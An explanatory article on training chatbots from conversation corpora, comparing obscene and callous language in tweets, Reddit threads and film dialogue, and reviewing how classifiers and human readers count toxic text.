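# Obscene and Callous Language in Social-Media Training Data, and Movie Subtitles as an Alternative

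## How chatbots learn from recorded conversations

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Early chatbots followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. ELIZA, for example, which Joseph Weizenbaum presented in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing the user's statements. Since the mid-2010s, developers have mostly trained chatbots on a corpus, a body of text collected for training or study. They want text in which people talk to each other, and public social media offers more of it than any other source. But many replies there are obscene, unkind or both, and a chatbot that learns from them can produce more of them. Some developers have instead used the subtitles and scripts of films and television programmes, because professional writers wrote the dialogue.

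### Predicting the recorded reply

Underneath a modern chatbot is a language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spreads the remainder over other words. To generate text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the word after that. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English the two mostly coincide.)

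A dialogue model is a language model that developers train to produce the next reply in a conversation. They start by splitting recorded conversations into pairs. Each pair consists of a context, which is what the speakers have said so far, and the reply that somebody actually gave. A turn is everything one speaker says before another speaks. A conversation of four turns yields three pairs, because every turn after the first can serve as the reply to what preceded it. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the format with three turns of small talk, the last of which asks about the weather, and the reply "It doesn't feel like February."

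During training the model receives the context and computes how probable the recorded reply is. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, write this as a product with one factor for each word:

p(reply | context) = p(word 1 | context) × p(word 2 | context, word 1) × …

The vertical bar means "given". An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to increase the product, and repeats this over millions of pairs. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) give an example in which one person says "ABC" and the other replies "WXYZ", and the model learns to map the first string to the second.

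In an invented example, someone writes "I failed my driving test" on a forum, and a stranger answers "who cares". Before training on this pair, the model gives "who" a probability of 0.05 and then "cares" a probability of 0.2, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.01. After some training, the two word probabilities rise to 0.1 and 0.4, and the probability of the reply rises to 0.04. Developers track this progress with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Here it falls from 10 to 5, as if the model had to choose among five equally likely words at each step instead of ten.

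A model counts as improved when it gives the recorded reply a higher probability. If someone writes that they failed a test and a stranger replies "who cares", training raises the probability of "who cares" in the same way it would have raised that of "oh no" if the stranger had written that instead. The formula includes only the words of the context and the reply, not how the person who failed the test might feel. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, making "who cares" more likely makes other replies less likely, including sympathetic ones.

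The proportions of different replies in the corpus therefore matter a lot. If a hundred people report a failed test in the same words, and seventy get the reply "who cares" and thirty get "oh no", training pushes the model towards probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which predict those replies best. A program that draws at random from these probabilities will give the callous answer about seven times in ten. A program that always takes the most probable word, the simplest method that Vinyals and Le describe, will give it every time. Real contexts are rarely identical, so a real model combines what it has learned from similar ones. Its probabilities match the proportions less exactly, but training still pushes it towards whatever people usually wrote.

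Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, conclude that such models "must learn to simulate the behaviour of the agents in the training corpus". Vinyals and Le acknowledge that predicting the next step does not capture people's goals in conversation, which are usually longer-term. They were thinking more of exchanging information than of kindness, but the same gap between prediction and people's goals applies to both. A model they trained on film subtitles answered the instruction "be moral!" with "be a man!", which is plausible film dialogue but not a useful reply.

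Chatbots also learn sympathetic language by imitation. A model trained on a corpus full of people saying "I'm sorry to hear that" will produce the phrase too, without judging that the moment calls for sympathy.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Few developers train on a single corpus. Pre-training is the first stage, on a large amount of broad text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer changes the text between stages but can keep the same prediction procedure. Two stages are useful because a model needs a great deal of text to become fluent, and the conversations a developer would most like it to copy are scarce. *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* (2021) describes a typical plan of pre-training on a huge quantity of dialogue, empathetic or not, and then fine-tuning on a much smaller empathetic set.

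In an early experiment, pre-training improved a model's predictions but may have made its replies worse. Li, Su and colleagues (2017), in *DailyDialog*, trained a model on their own corpus of everyday conversations and measured a perplexity of 55.94 (lower is better). When they first pre-trained the same kind of model on three million short excerpts from film subtitles, perplexity dropped to 35.01. But the pre-trained model's replies shared fewer word sequences with the replies in the test conversations, and the score for two-word sequences fell from 0.146 to 0.120. In one test case, a hotel guest asks for the bill by ten in the morning and the clerk answers, "You can be sure of that, sir." A model without pre-training continued with "all right, sir", while the pre-trained model produced "how long will it take to get there?"

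Li and colleagues attribute the problem to differences between film lines and daily talk. The evidence is weak, consisting of a few examples and a word-overlap score that they call inadequate for dialogue. But if they are right, the first corpus a chatbot is trained on still affects its replies after it is trained on a second.

This point has become more important as pre-training has grown. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models Jurafsky and Martin cite, trained on over 15 trillion tokens. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) list books, news articles, code and web-forum conversations among the documents a model learns to continue during pre-training. They argue that predicting a forum discussion well means simulating its participants, including their personalities. So a developer who fine-tunes a ready-made model on film dialogue has not avoided social media. Choosing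 a different source avoids it completely only if the developer trains from scratch.

### Where the conversations come from

Most of the options were already in use by the late 2010s. Csaky and Recski (2021) compare ten English corpora in *The Gutenberg Dialogue Dataset* and find that the carefully made ones are small and the large ones are noisy. Carefully made corpora include conversations that developers pay people to write, such as those of Fainberg, Krause and colleagues (2018) in *Talking to myself*.

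| Source | Size of a typical corpus | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets and replies | about 5 million utterances | Csaky and Recski |
| Reddit threads, 2015–2018 | 3.7 billion comments, giving 727 million context–reply pairs | Henderson and colleagues |
| English subtitle files | 441 million lines, giving about 317 million pairs | Henderson and colleagues |
| Film scripts (the Cornell corpus) | 305,000 utterances from 617 films | Serban and colleagues |
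| English-teaching dialogues (DailyDialog) | 13,118 dialogues of about 8 turns | Li and colleagues |
| Conversations by paid workers | 24,283 conversations | Fainberg and colleagues |

The gap is larger than it appears in the table. If every turn after the first in a conversation counts as a reply, DailyDialog yields about 90,000 pairs and Reddit yields about eight thousand times as many.

Tweets are short because Twitter limits their length, and developers can use the data attached to each one to work out who was answering whom. But Twitter requires developers to delete their copies of tweets that users retract, so two teams can hardly train on the same Twitter corpus a few years apart. Gao and colleagues mention a 2013 collection that had lost about a quarter of its tweets by 2015.

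Reddit sets no such limit on length. *Conversational Contextual Cues* (2016) describes a Reddit discussion as a tree, in which users comment on a post and then on one another's comments, indefinitely. To turn the tree into training pairs, Henderson and colleagues treat each comment as a reply and the chain of comments above it as the context. They drop pairs in which either text has fewer than 9 or more than 128 characters. The resulting data shows clearly who answered whom but is not much like a chat between two people. Csaky and Recski note that threads nearly always involve several speakers, all discussing the same post.

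Film dialogue comes from the subtitles or scripts of films and television shows. A subtitle file contains timed lines of on-screen text, usually without the speakers' names, so a developer has to guess where one turn stops and the next begins. Vinyals and Le assumed that every line had a new speaker. A script names the speaker of each line, but developers have far fewer scripts to work with. Serban and colleagues cite research that finds film dialogue close to spontaneous speech, with less garbling and repetition. However, it relies on events outside the conversation, which the text leaves out.

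DailyDialog is a gentle but narrow dataset, taken from websites where learners of English practise everyday conversation. The paper introducing it says that people in such dialogues do not ignore a question or abruptly change the subject, and that they respond to another's misery with phrases like "What a poor guy". Annotators who labelled every utterance for emotion marked 12.5% as happy and about 1% as angry.

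Fainberg and colleagues had one worker invent both sides of each conversation and paid 70 to 80 US cents per full-length conversation. They had also tried pairing workers, but people waited so long for each other's replies that only about half of the tasks were completed. Even at the lower rate, collecting as many dialogue pairs as subtitles provide for free would cost more than ten million dollars.

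### Obscene, callous and toxic

Complaints about social-media data tend to combine two separate faults. *A Multi-Turn Emotionally Engaging Dialog Model* (Xie, Svikhnushina and Pu, 2019), for example, cites "obscene and callous exchanges" as the reason for choosing film dialogue. A reply is obscene if it uses profane, sexual or vulgar wording, whether or not it attacks anyone. It is callous if it shows indifference to or contempt for another person's feelings, with or without rude words. Researchers more often use the word "toxic", a broad label for rude, insulting, threatening or hateful text.

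Suppose a user types "my dog died". The reply "Oh shit, I'm so sorry" is obscene but kind, while "It was only a dog" is clean but callous. "Who gives a shit about your dog?" is both obscene and callous, and "I'm so sorry, how old was he?" is neither. Most people would call the third reply toxic. They would probably disagree about whether "It was only a dog" is toxic, since it doesn't insult or threaten anyone, though it may well hurt more than the swearing does.

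The oldest remedy is to have a program discard every sentence that contains a word from a list of banned words. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2025) describes how developers used this method to remove sentences with offensive words from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which contains 156 billion tokens of English web text. Fainberg and colleagues used a milder version on their paid workers' conversations, flagging only those with many words from a bad-words list. With this check and another for near-duplicates, they rejected 145 conversations, about 0.6%.

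Of the four replies about the dog, the strict version of the list deletes the two that contain "shit", one sympathetic and one callous. This leaves one kind reply and one callous one, so half the replies are callous both before and after the cleaning. On a real corpus, the list would do somewhat better if people who swear at strangers are also more often unkind to them, which seems likely, but any such benefit would be a by-product of removing swear words.

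A longer list would not solve the problem, because whether a reply is callous depends on its context. "It was only a dog" is comforting to someone who thought there was a burglar in the garden, but callous to someone whose dog has just died. A program that checks replies one sentence at a time cannot tell these uses apart.

A developer who wants a chatbot free of obscene and callous language can change the source of the training data, clean it, or correct the model afterwards. With a different source, the model imitates different people, such as film characters, including how they treat each other. To clean the data, the developer keeps the social-media corpus but deletes the bad pairs, using a word list or a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. Neither method changes the training objective, so the model still copies whatever remains. Correction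 leaves the mixed data as it is and changes the model's replies. In the stage that Marks and colleagues call post-training, developers reinforce helpful replies and make harmful ones less probable. Somebody has to decide which replies are harmful, but a person can consider context that a word list can't, such as the dead dog.

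## The argument for film dialogue and its first evidence

The phrase "obscene and callous exchanges" comes from a paper about MEED (Multi-turn Emotionally Engaging Dialog model), a chatbot that Xie and colleagues built to give replies that suit the user's emotions. Some earlier chatbots needed a label with each message specifying which emotion to express. Others followed a hand-written rule, such as mirroring or reversing the user's emotion. In *Towards Empathetic Open-Domain Chatbots*, a doctoral thesis covering MEED and its successors, Xie (2022) objects that labels are impractical in real use and that psychologists have not confirmed that any such rule is suitable everywhere.

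MEED uses neither. It learns how to react to feelings from the conversations in its corpus, so the corpus matters even more than usual.

### Four premises

Xie and colleagues give their reasons for choosing film dialogue at the end of their review of earlier work. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Obscene and callous exchanges are common on social media.
2. A dialogue model trained on social media would learn to produce them.
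3. Film dialogue contains fewer of them.
4. Dialogue by professional writers is of better quality.

The case against social media depends on all of the first three premises. If films contained as much abuse as Twitter, switching to them would achieve nothing, even if models copy their training data faithfully. Each premise also has to hold separately for obscenity and for callousness, because a script can have no swearing and still be full of characters who belittle each other.

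In their claim about quality, Xie and colleagues compare film dialogue with conversations that developers pay online workers to write, not with tweets. The comparison is a reason to choose film dialogue over hired writers for someone who already agrees that social media is too rude, but it gives no reason to think that film characters are kinder than Reddit users.

The premise about learning is the easiest to accept, given how training works, though experiments are needed to show how much abuse models pick up in practice. The other claims about abuse concern what people and film characters say, so a developer could check them by counting. Xie and colleagues cited another paper instead of counting.

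### Where the citation leads

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new corpus for training and testing empathetic chatbots. Rashkin and colleagues point out that developers train most powerful language models on barely curated web text, social-media conversations and books. They write that "it might be the case" that such models "could exhibit some of the aggressive and callous responses" that people have observed in spontaneous internet conversations.

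In this sentence, Rashkin and colleagues treat callous replies on the internet as an observed fact, without estimating how common they are. They present the effect on models as a possibility, using both "might" and "could". They also use the word "aggressive" where Xie and colleagues write "obscene", although a reply can easily be one without the other. Later in the paper, they test how empathetic Reddit-trained models seem to human raters, but do not count obscene or callous replies.

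Rashkin and colleagues cite Anderson (2015) for the observed fact. That paper, *Ask Me Anything*, is a four-page introduction to Reddit for librarians, published in the trade journal *Library Hi Tech News*. It explains how voting works, who uses the site and how a library might answer students' questions there. One section, on the good, the bad and the ugly, covers how users behave.

Much of that section is favourable. Anderson calls the community generally welcoming to newcomers who follow its etiquette, and reports that members vote down rudeness and trolling. Anderson informally observed several subreddits, the topic-based forums that make up Reddit, and found many examples of users helping one another, from seriously discussing suicide to identifying a half-remembered children's book. Anderson also retells a news story about a father who asked users to edit the medical tubes out of a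 photograph of his dead baby daughter. They sent back retouched pictures, personal stories and words of comfort.

Anderson's unfavourable material about Reddit comes mainly from the site's rules and from the press. Anderson notes that the rules do not restrict offensive content, that Reddit leaves most moderation to volunteers, and that anonymity has led to cases of cyberbullying. The worst example is the user Violentacrez, whom the online publication Gawker exposed in 2012 for posting racism, pornography and gore. Anderson also describes how users searching for the Boston Marathon bombers wrongly identified an innocent person.

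Anderson gives no count of abusive comments and does not discuss the tone of tweets. The words "callous", "aggressive" and "obscene" do not appear in the article. Violentacrez was one user of a site that, by Anderson's figures, had over 150 million visitors in February 2015 and 9,379 active communities. The case is also a poor match for the worry about chatbots, since someone can fill a forum with gore without replying to a person in distress. The cyberbullying is more relevant, but Anderson gives it only one sentence.

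Social media may still be as callous as Xie and colleagues believe. But the article they indirectly rely on was not meant to settle that question, and it offers about as little support for their view as for the opposite one.

### What Xie and colleagues trained on

Xie and colleagues took their film dialogue from scripts, although they speak of subtitles. Their version of the source, the Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus, has 83,097 dialogues and 304,713 utterances. With scripts, they did not have to guess who was speaking, as they would have with subtitle files, so MEED's results are a poor guide to how well subtitles would work.

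The corpus was the work of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, who had no chatbot in mind. In real conversation, people unconsciously copy each other's use of small words such as "the" and "of". Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee wanted to know whether screenwriters reproduce this habit in their characters. For each of nine classes of words, they calculated:

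coordination = p(reply uses the class | previous line uses it) − p(reply uses the class)

A positive result means that characters use a class of words, such as articles, more often just after the other speaker has used it. The results were positive for all nine classes. But when the researchers compared them with earlier results from Twitter, Twitter users coordinated in this way more than film characters did on every class. This compares the two sources directly, but on grammar rather than manners.

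Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee warn that film dialogues "are not truthful representations of real-life conversations". Screenwriters have to advance the plot, reveal character and make the jokes funny. Their characters don't have to be kind, and a plot usually needs some conflict. A cruel reply can be excellent screenwriting, so even if professionals do write better dialogue, a chatbot shouldn't necessarily answer people the way their characters do. The corpus's makers also didn't clean it with chatbots in mind. They describe removing duplicate scripts and matching films and characters to an online film database, but no screening for offensive lines.

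Xie and colleagues trained MEED first on the film scripts and then on DailyDialog, the small set of English-teaching dialogues. They call the Cornell corpus "bigger but noisier", which is somewhat at odds with the claim about professional quality. The second stage also makes MEED harder to interpret as a test of film dialogue, because any politeness in its replies may come from DailyDialog.

### What the evaluation compared

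MEED's distinctive feature is a component for emotion. Welivita and Pu (2020) describe the design in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*. One part of the network tracks the conversation in two layers, combining words into utterances and utterances into a history. A separate part processes the emotional information in each earlier utterance. The program uses both to generate a reply.

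Xie and colleagues compared MEED with two simpler designs. The simplest, a sequence-to-sequence model of the kind Vinyals and Le used, reads the context as one string of words and then produces the reply. The other has MEED's two-layer history but no component for emotion. They trained all three on the same film scripts and DailyDialog conversations, and MEED had the lowest perplexity.

Four student raters then judged the models' replies to 100 dialogues for grammar, fit with the context and emotional appropriateness. These are the average scores for emotional appropriateness, out of 2:

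| Design | Trained on film scripts, then DailyDialog | Trained on social media |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.688 | not tried |
| Two-layer history, no emotion component | 0.895 | not tried |
| MEED | 0.917 | not tried |

MEED clearly beat the simplest design. It led the middle one by only 0.022, a difference Xie and colleagues report as not statistically significant. If each rater judged all 100 dialogues, that gap is about nine points over 400 ratings, so a single slightly stricter rater could have erased it. Most of the improvement seems to come from tracking the conversation properly, and the emotion component seems to add little or nothing. All three designs average below 1, the middle of the scale.

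The empty column matters more to the argument about film dialogue than any of these scores. The evaluation holds the data fixed and varies the design, so it can show which design learns best from a given corpus. Testing whether film dialogue makes chatbots less obscene or callous would require training the same design once on film dialogue and once on a similar amount of social media. Even a perfect score of 2 for MEED would not show how the same design would have done if trained on Reddit. It might have done worse, as the argument implies, or just as well.

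The raters' question was also too broad to isolate abuse. A reply can be emotionally inappropriate because it is contemptuous or because the model has misidentified the user's emotion. In one published example, someone complains about an awful concert and a baseline model answers "Congratulations!" This might sound like mockery to the person complaining, but the model was trained only on film scripts and English lessons, not social media. It had more likely learned "Congratulations!" as a common reply to news without learning to distinguish good news from bad, a mistake that politer training data would not correct.

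### Other responses to the same worry

Rashkin and colleagues shared the concern about callous replies, but they hired 810 workers in the United States to hold new conversations instead of using film dialogue. In each pair, one worker described a situation in which they had felt a particular emotion, such as pride or fear, and the other responded. The resulting corpus, EmpatheticDialogues, contains 24,850 short conversations spread fairly evenly over 32 emotions.

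They had another reason to avoid social media, which is better supported than the one about callousness. People don't know how many others will see their posts, and they choose their subjects accordingly. Rashkin and colleagues cite research showing that people share more intense and negative emotions through private channels. Public posts would therefore include too few of the conversations in which a chatbot most needs to be kind, even if every reply were friendly. Films show private conversations, though writers invent them for an audience.

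Welivita and Pu also rejected Twitter data, writing that it is often noisy and short and "may contain a lot of toxic responses rather than compassionate ones". Like Xie and colleagues, they give no count. Although Pu was one of the three creators of MEED, which drew on film dialogue, the two also rejected film and television transcripts, because these turn speech into text and so do not fully represent conversations held only in writing. They chose EmpatheticDialogues, for which workers were told to show empathy.

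They also looked at how listeners in that corpus respond. An expert labelled 521 sentences from 160 of the conversations by purpose. About 24% asked a question, 22% acknowledged what the speaker had said, and 13% consoled or sympathized. Only six sentences, or 1.15%, expressed disapproval. The sample is small and disapproval is not the same as callousness, but the result gives some idea of what developers get when they pay for kind dialogue. Xie and colleagues offered no comparable breakdown for film dialogue.

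By 2022, two of MEED's creators were using Reddit. For *AFEC*, Xie, Li and Pu (2022) collected posts from r/CasualConversation, a forum for everyday chat, along with 1.9 million direct replies. They complain that conversations from subtitles, including a million-dialogue collection they had helped to build, are "often noisy" and only partly overlap with the topics of daily life. Their nine rules for cleaning or discarding Reddit text cover such things as links and deleted posts but not profanity, and they do not report how much abuse the forum contained. Still, they evidently saw no need to avoid all of Reddit, whose forums differ far more than the phrase "social media" suggests.

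The same paper includes a comparison closer to the missing experiment. Eight freelance workers rated chatbots' replies to 200 conversation openings as good, okay or bad, with one worker judging each opening. The ratings were based on whether the replies made sense and suited the speaker's emotions. The workers rated 28% of MEED2's replies bad, compared with 43.5% of BlenderBot's. Xie and Pu had pre-trained MEED2, a successor to MEED, on film subtitles, while BlenderBot's developers had pre-trained it on Reddit.

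The gap favours film dialogue, but the two chatbots differ in much more than their first training corpus. They have different designs, and only MEED2 has a component for choosing the emotion or intent of its reply. Their developers also fine-tuned them on different conversations. MEED2's came from EmpatheticDialogues, which also supplied some of the test openings. A "bad" reply could also be incoherent without being unkind. Xie, Li and Pu suggest a simpler reason for MEED2's success, which is that the raters liked its tendency to ask questions.

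## Counting abuse in tweets, Reddit threads and film dialogue

Researchers can test whether social media contains more obscene and callous replies than film dialogue by counting them in a sample of each. They need a definition of abuse and a way to decide which lines meet it. Most existing counts use two labels, hate speech and offensive language. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion. Offensive language covers other insults and, in most studies, swearing, so it overlaps heavily with obscene language. Neither label covers a callous reply in polite words.

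### Word lists, classifiers and human readers

The simplest method is to count the lines that contain a word from a list. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can measure hate speech badly. The study sampled about 25,000 tweets containing at least one term that internet users had identified as hateful, so a count based on the list alone would have labelled all of them hateful. At least three online workers read each tweet, and the majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the tweets. The workers judged 76% to be offensive but not hateful, and about 17% to be neither, partly because the list includes words such as "bird" and "charlie".

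Developers train a toxicity classifier on texts that people have labelled, and an algorithm learns which features tend to go with each label. Davidson and colleagues trained theirs on tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. It uses a tweet's words, short word sequences, length, grammar and sentiment to calculate a probability for each category, then assigns the most probable one.

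Precision is the share of flagged texts that should have been flagged, and recall is the share of texts that should be flagged that the program catches. For hate speech, the classifier had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61, so most of the tweets it labeled hateful were not, and it missed almost four in ten of those that were. It missed one tweet that contained no slur but described everyone except Anglo-Saxon Protestants as "foreign filth". It wrongly flagged some rap lyrics and some slurs that people used casually among themselves. Errors of this kind affect some dialects more than others. The classifier did much better on offensive language, which made up most of the sample, so its overall precision was 0.91.

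Human readers provide the standard for judging classifiers, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 36 people to label 240,000 tweets. Three people read each tweet, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. In the earlier study by Davidson and colleagues, some workers seem to have labelled a remark that curiosity is "a bitch" as hate speech, and the researchers suspect that they were skimming. The workers also tended to call racist and homophobic words hateful but sexist ones merely offensive, and a classifier trained on their labels learns the same distinction.

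### What errors do to a count

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 replies, of which 3,000 (3%) are offensive. A classifier that catches 74% of the offensive replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 2,220 offensive replies and 1,940 inoffensive ones. Only about 53% of the 4,160 flagged replies are offensive. Even a 2% false-positive rate produces almost as many false alarms as correct flags, because inoffensive replies are so much more common.

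The share of replies that the classifier flags is:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

In the example, this is 0.74 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.0416, so the classifier would label 4.16% of replies offensive when the true rate is 3%. The error can also distort comparisons between corpora when its size differs between them, as three invented corpora show. The classifier's recall is 74% on all three.

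| Corpus | Truly offensive | False-alarm rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2% | 4.16% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 2.72% |
| C | 3% | 1% | 3.19% |

Corpus A contains three times as much offensive language as B, but the classifier flags only about one and a half times as many replies because false alarms hide much of the difference. A and C contain the same amount, yet C looks cleaner because its wording causes fewer false alarms. This second problem is serious when comparing tweets with film dialogue, since a classifier trained on tweets will probably make different mistakes on screenplays.

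Classifiers also make more errors on everyday text than published tests suggest. Tonneau and colleagues tested many hate-speech classifiers using average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks hateful texts above all others. The classifiers averaged 87.2% on test cases written by researchers, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on randomly chosen tweets. Academic datasets usually contain far more hate than Twitter does, which makes it easier to find. The classifiers also confused hate with offence. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful.

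For most of the past decade, the standard classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The program scores each text from 0 to 1 without using the text before it, so "It was only a dog" gets the same score whether it is meant to be comforting or callous. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a text is 80% toxic or that 80% of readers would object to it. Researchers count a text as toxic if its score is above a cut-off they choose, so the count depends on the cut-off.

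Jigsaw also retrained the program and did not always announce it. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which a later version rated about half as many of the same test prompts toxic as an earlier one had. Counts from two different years can therefore differ even if people were equally rude in both. Researchers will be unable to repeat any of these counts after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published the program's scores for 5.9 million short texts so that others can keep studying its behaviour.

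### One classifier on tweets, Reddit and film scripts

A fair comparison should at least use the same classifier on every source. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) did this with Davidson and colleagues' classifier. (A different Henderson led the team that turned Reddit threads into training pairs.) The paper's film corpus was the Cornell collection of scripts, on which Xie and colleagues later trained MEED. The last column of this table adds the first two, since the classifier puts each text in only one category.

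| Corpus | Hate speech | Offensive language | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.63% | 3.63% | 4.26% |
| Reddit, politics | 2.38% | 4.50% | 6.88% |
| Film scripts (Cornell) | 0.66% | 2.28% | 2.94% |
| Ubuntu technical support | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.14% |

Film dialogue contained hate speech at the same rate as the tweets, but less offensive language. If the counts are right, replacing the tweets with film scripts would cut the share of flagged lines by about 31%, and replacing the Reddit comments would cut it by 57%. About one line in 34 of the film corpus would still be flagged.

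The Reddit row covers political discussion, where people are likely to be angrier than in a forum about cooking or everyday life, so it is weak evidence about Reddit as a whole. The Ubuntu corpus, in which people discuss problems with a computer operating system online, is by far the cleanest of the four. Online conversation can evidently be much less offensive than film dialogue when people have something practical to talk about.

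In the Ubuntu corpus, the classifier also labelled "killing a process", which means stopping a program, as hate speech. Henderson and colleagues wrote a script to remove these false positives. They noticed the problem because technical support shouldn't contain much hate. Similar mistakes would be harder to spot in films, where characters do threaten to kill each other.

The hate-speech figures are especially doubtful. In tests, Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled about 2% of inoffensive tweets as hate speech. Those tweets all contained a word from the list of hateful terms, so the classifier should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary tweets. But the rates for Twitter and film dialogue are both below 0.7%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would account for most of either figure. The two sources might contain equal amounts of hate speech, or the classifier might make similar numbers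 of mistakes on both.

Differences in false alarms could also explain the gap in offensive language, which is 1.35 percentage points, but they would have to be larger. Henderson and colleagues looked through samples of the classifier's decisions and thought it did relatively well, so these film scripts were most likely somewhat less offensive than these tweets.

Twitter users swear more than film characters, but they also seem to use more positive language. Henderson and colleagues also ran a program that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The Twitter corpus averaged 0.40, the film scripts 0.09 and the Reddit comments −0.18. The program was made for social media, so it may rate tweets more accurately than screenplays, and positive wording is not the same as kindness. Still, someone who wants a warm chatbot might care about this gap as much as about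 swearing.

In *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021) found a much larger difference between Twitter and films. They wanted examples of people answering abuse politely, which they hoped would teach chatbots to do the same. They ran a Microsoft toxicity detector and a list of 320 swear words on four corpora, and kept pairs in which the first line was toxic and the reply was not. They found about one such pair per hundred turns in each of two film corpora, one of them the Cornell scripts, and 14 per hundred turns on Twitter.

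The Reddit corpus in the same study yielded fewer than one pair per hundred dialogues, and the rate per turn is even lower because each dialogue has at least two turns. Reddit therefore looks cleaner than film dialogue here, although its political comments were the worst of the sources Henderson and colleagues examined. The two studies used different Reddit data and different detectors, and they counted different things. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues discarded every pair with a toxic reply, so a corpus in which people always answered insults with insults would have yielded none. Their numbers give some idea of how often people on Twitter say something toxic, but they don't measure how often people reply that way.

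### How much social media varies

*HateDay*, the most careful count of abuse on Twitter, used human readers rather than a classifier. It took a random sample of tweets posted on 21 September 2022, excluding retweets, in eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. The readers found that 0.7% were hateful on average. Henderson and colleagues measured a similar rate, 0.63%, though the match may be partly luck, given how many errors their classifier made. Rates by country ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

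Hate speech appears to be rare on Twitter, but swearing and insults give developers more reason for concern. Neither figure is exactly what a chatbot developer needs, because a dialogue model learns from replies, and a random tweet is often not addressed to anyone in particular.

The choice of Reddit forum can affect the amount of abuse more than the choice between Reddit and films. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label about 336,000 posts from forums about artificial intelligence, and checked its labels against those of human readers. In four general forums, 4.4% of posts were toxic, compared with 30.0%, or 6.8 times as many, in 21 forums devoted to supporting, opposing or arguing about AI. By comparison, the politics comments that Henderson and colleagues studied contained 2.3 times as much flagged text as the film scripts.

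The targets also differed. In the general forums, about two thirds of the toxic posts attacked AI systems or the companies that make them, while in the forums that support AI, about two thirds attacked people who oppose it. A developer might want to keep an obscene rant about a software company out of a chatbot's training data, but the rant is not callous in the way that contempt for another user is. The overall toxicity rate counts both kinds of post together. The study also covers only the posts that open a thread, and most of the exchanges a chatbot would learn from are in the comments.

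*Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 9.96% of about 626,000 comments were toxic. The comments date from the first half of 2021, when many people were arguing about COVID vaccines. Most users posted no toxic comments, and within a given forum, the same person tended to be either consistently toxic or consistently not. This suggests that much of the abuse comes from a minority of users.

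The studies used different detectors, so these percentages don't show that discussions of health are twice as toxic as discussions of AI. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) used one classifier for both Twitter and Reddit, and found its sample of tweets less toxic overall than its Reddit titles. This is possibly because Reddit has more forums for adult content, whose titles a classifier is likely to rate as toxic. A developer can leave such forums out of the training data. Because the study compared tweets with titles and didn't compare replies on the two sites, it doesn't show which site has ruder conversations.

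### Six films labelled by hand

The closest equivalent to *HateDay* for film dialogue is a much smaller study, *How Hateful are Movies?* (von Boguszewski, Moin and colleagues, 2021). Paid online workers labelled 10,688 subtitles from six films, with three workers labelling each subtitle. They saw the subtitles in order, 40 at a time, so they had some context. They judged 13% to be offensive and 3% hateful. Both rates are more than four times the classifier's rates for the Cornell scripts.

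The choice of films probably explains much of this difference. Von Boguszewski and colleagues wanted plenty of hate speech to study, so they selected four films that IMDb users had tagged "hate-speech" or "racism". They added two tagged "friendship", which they expected to be milder.

| Film | Tag | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Django Unchained* | racism | 5% | 7% |
| *BlacKkKlansman* | hate-speech | 6% | 5% |
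| *American History X* | racism | 13% | 3% |
| *Pulp Fiction* | racism | 16% | 1% |
| *South Park* | friendship | 14% | 1% |
| *The Wolf of Wall Street* | friendship | 19% | 0.1% |

The differences between the six films are more useful than the averages, which can't be treated as typical of films in general. *The Wolf of Wall Street* has the most offensive language but almost no hate speech, with three hateful lines out of 3,063. *Django Unchained*, which is about slavery, has the most hate speech and the least offensive language. A developer who removed the films with the most offensive language would therefore have kept the one with the most hate speech. About 18% of lines in the two films tagged "friendship" are offensive, compared with 10% in the other four, so tags are a poor guide to which films are suitable for a chatbot.

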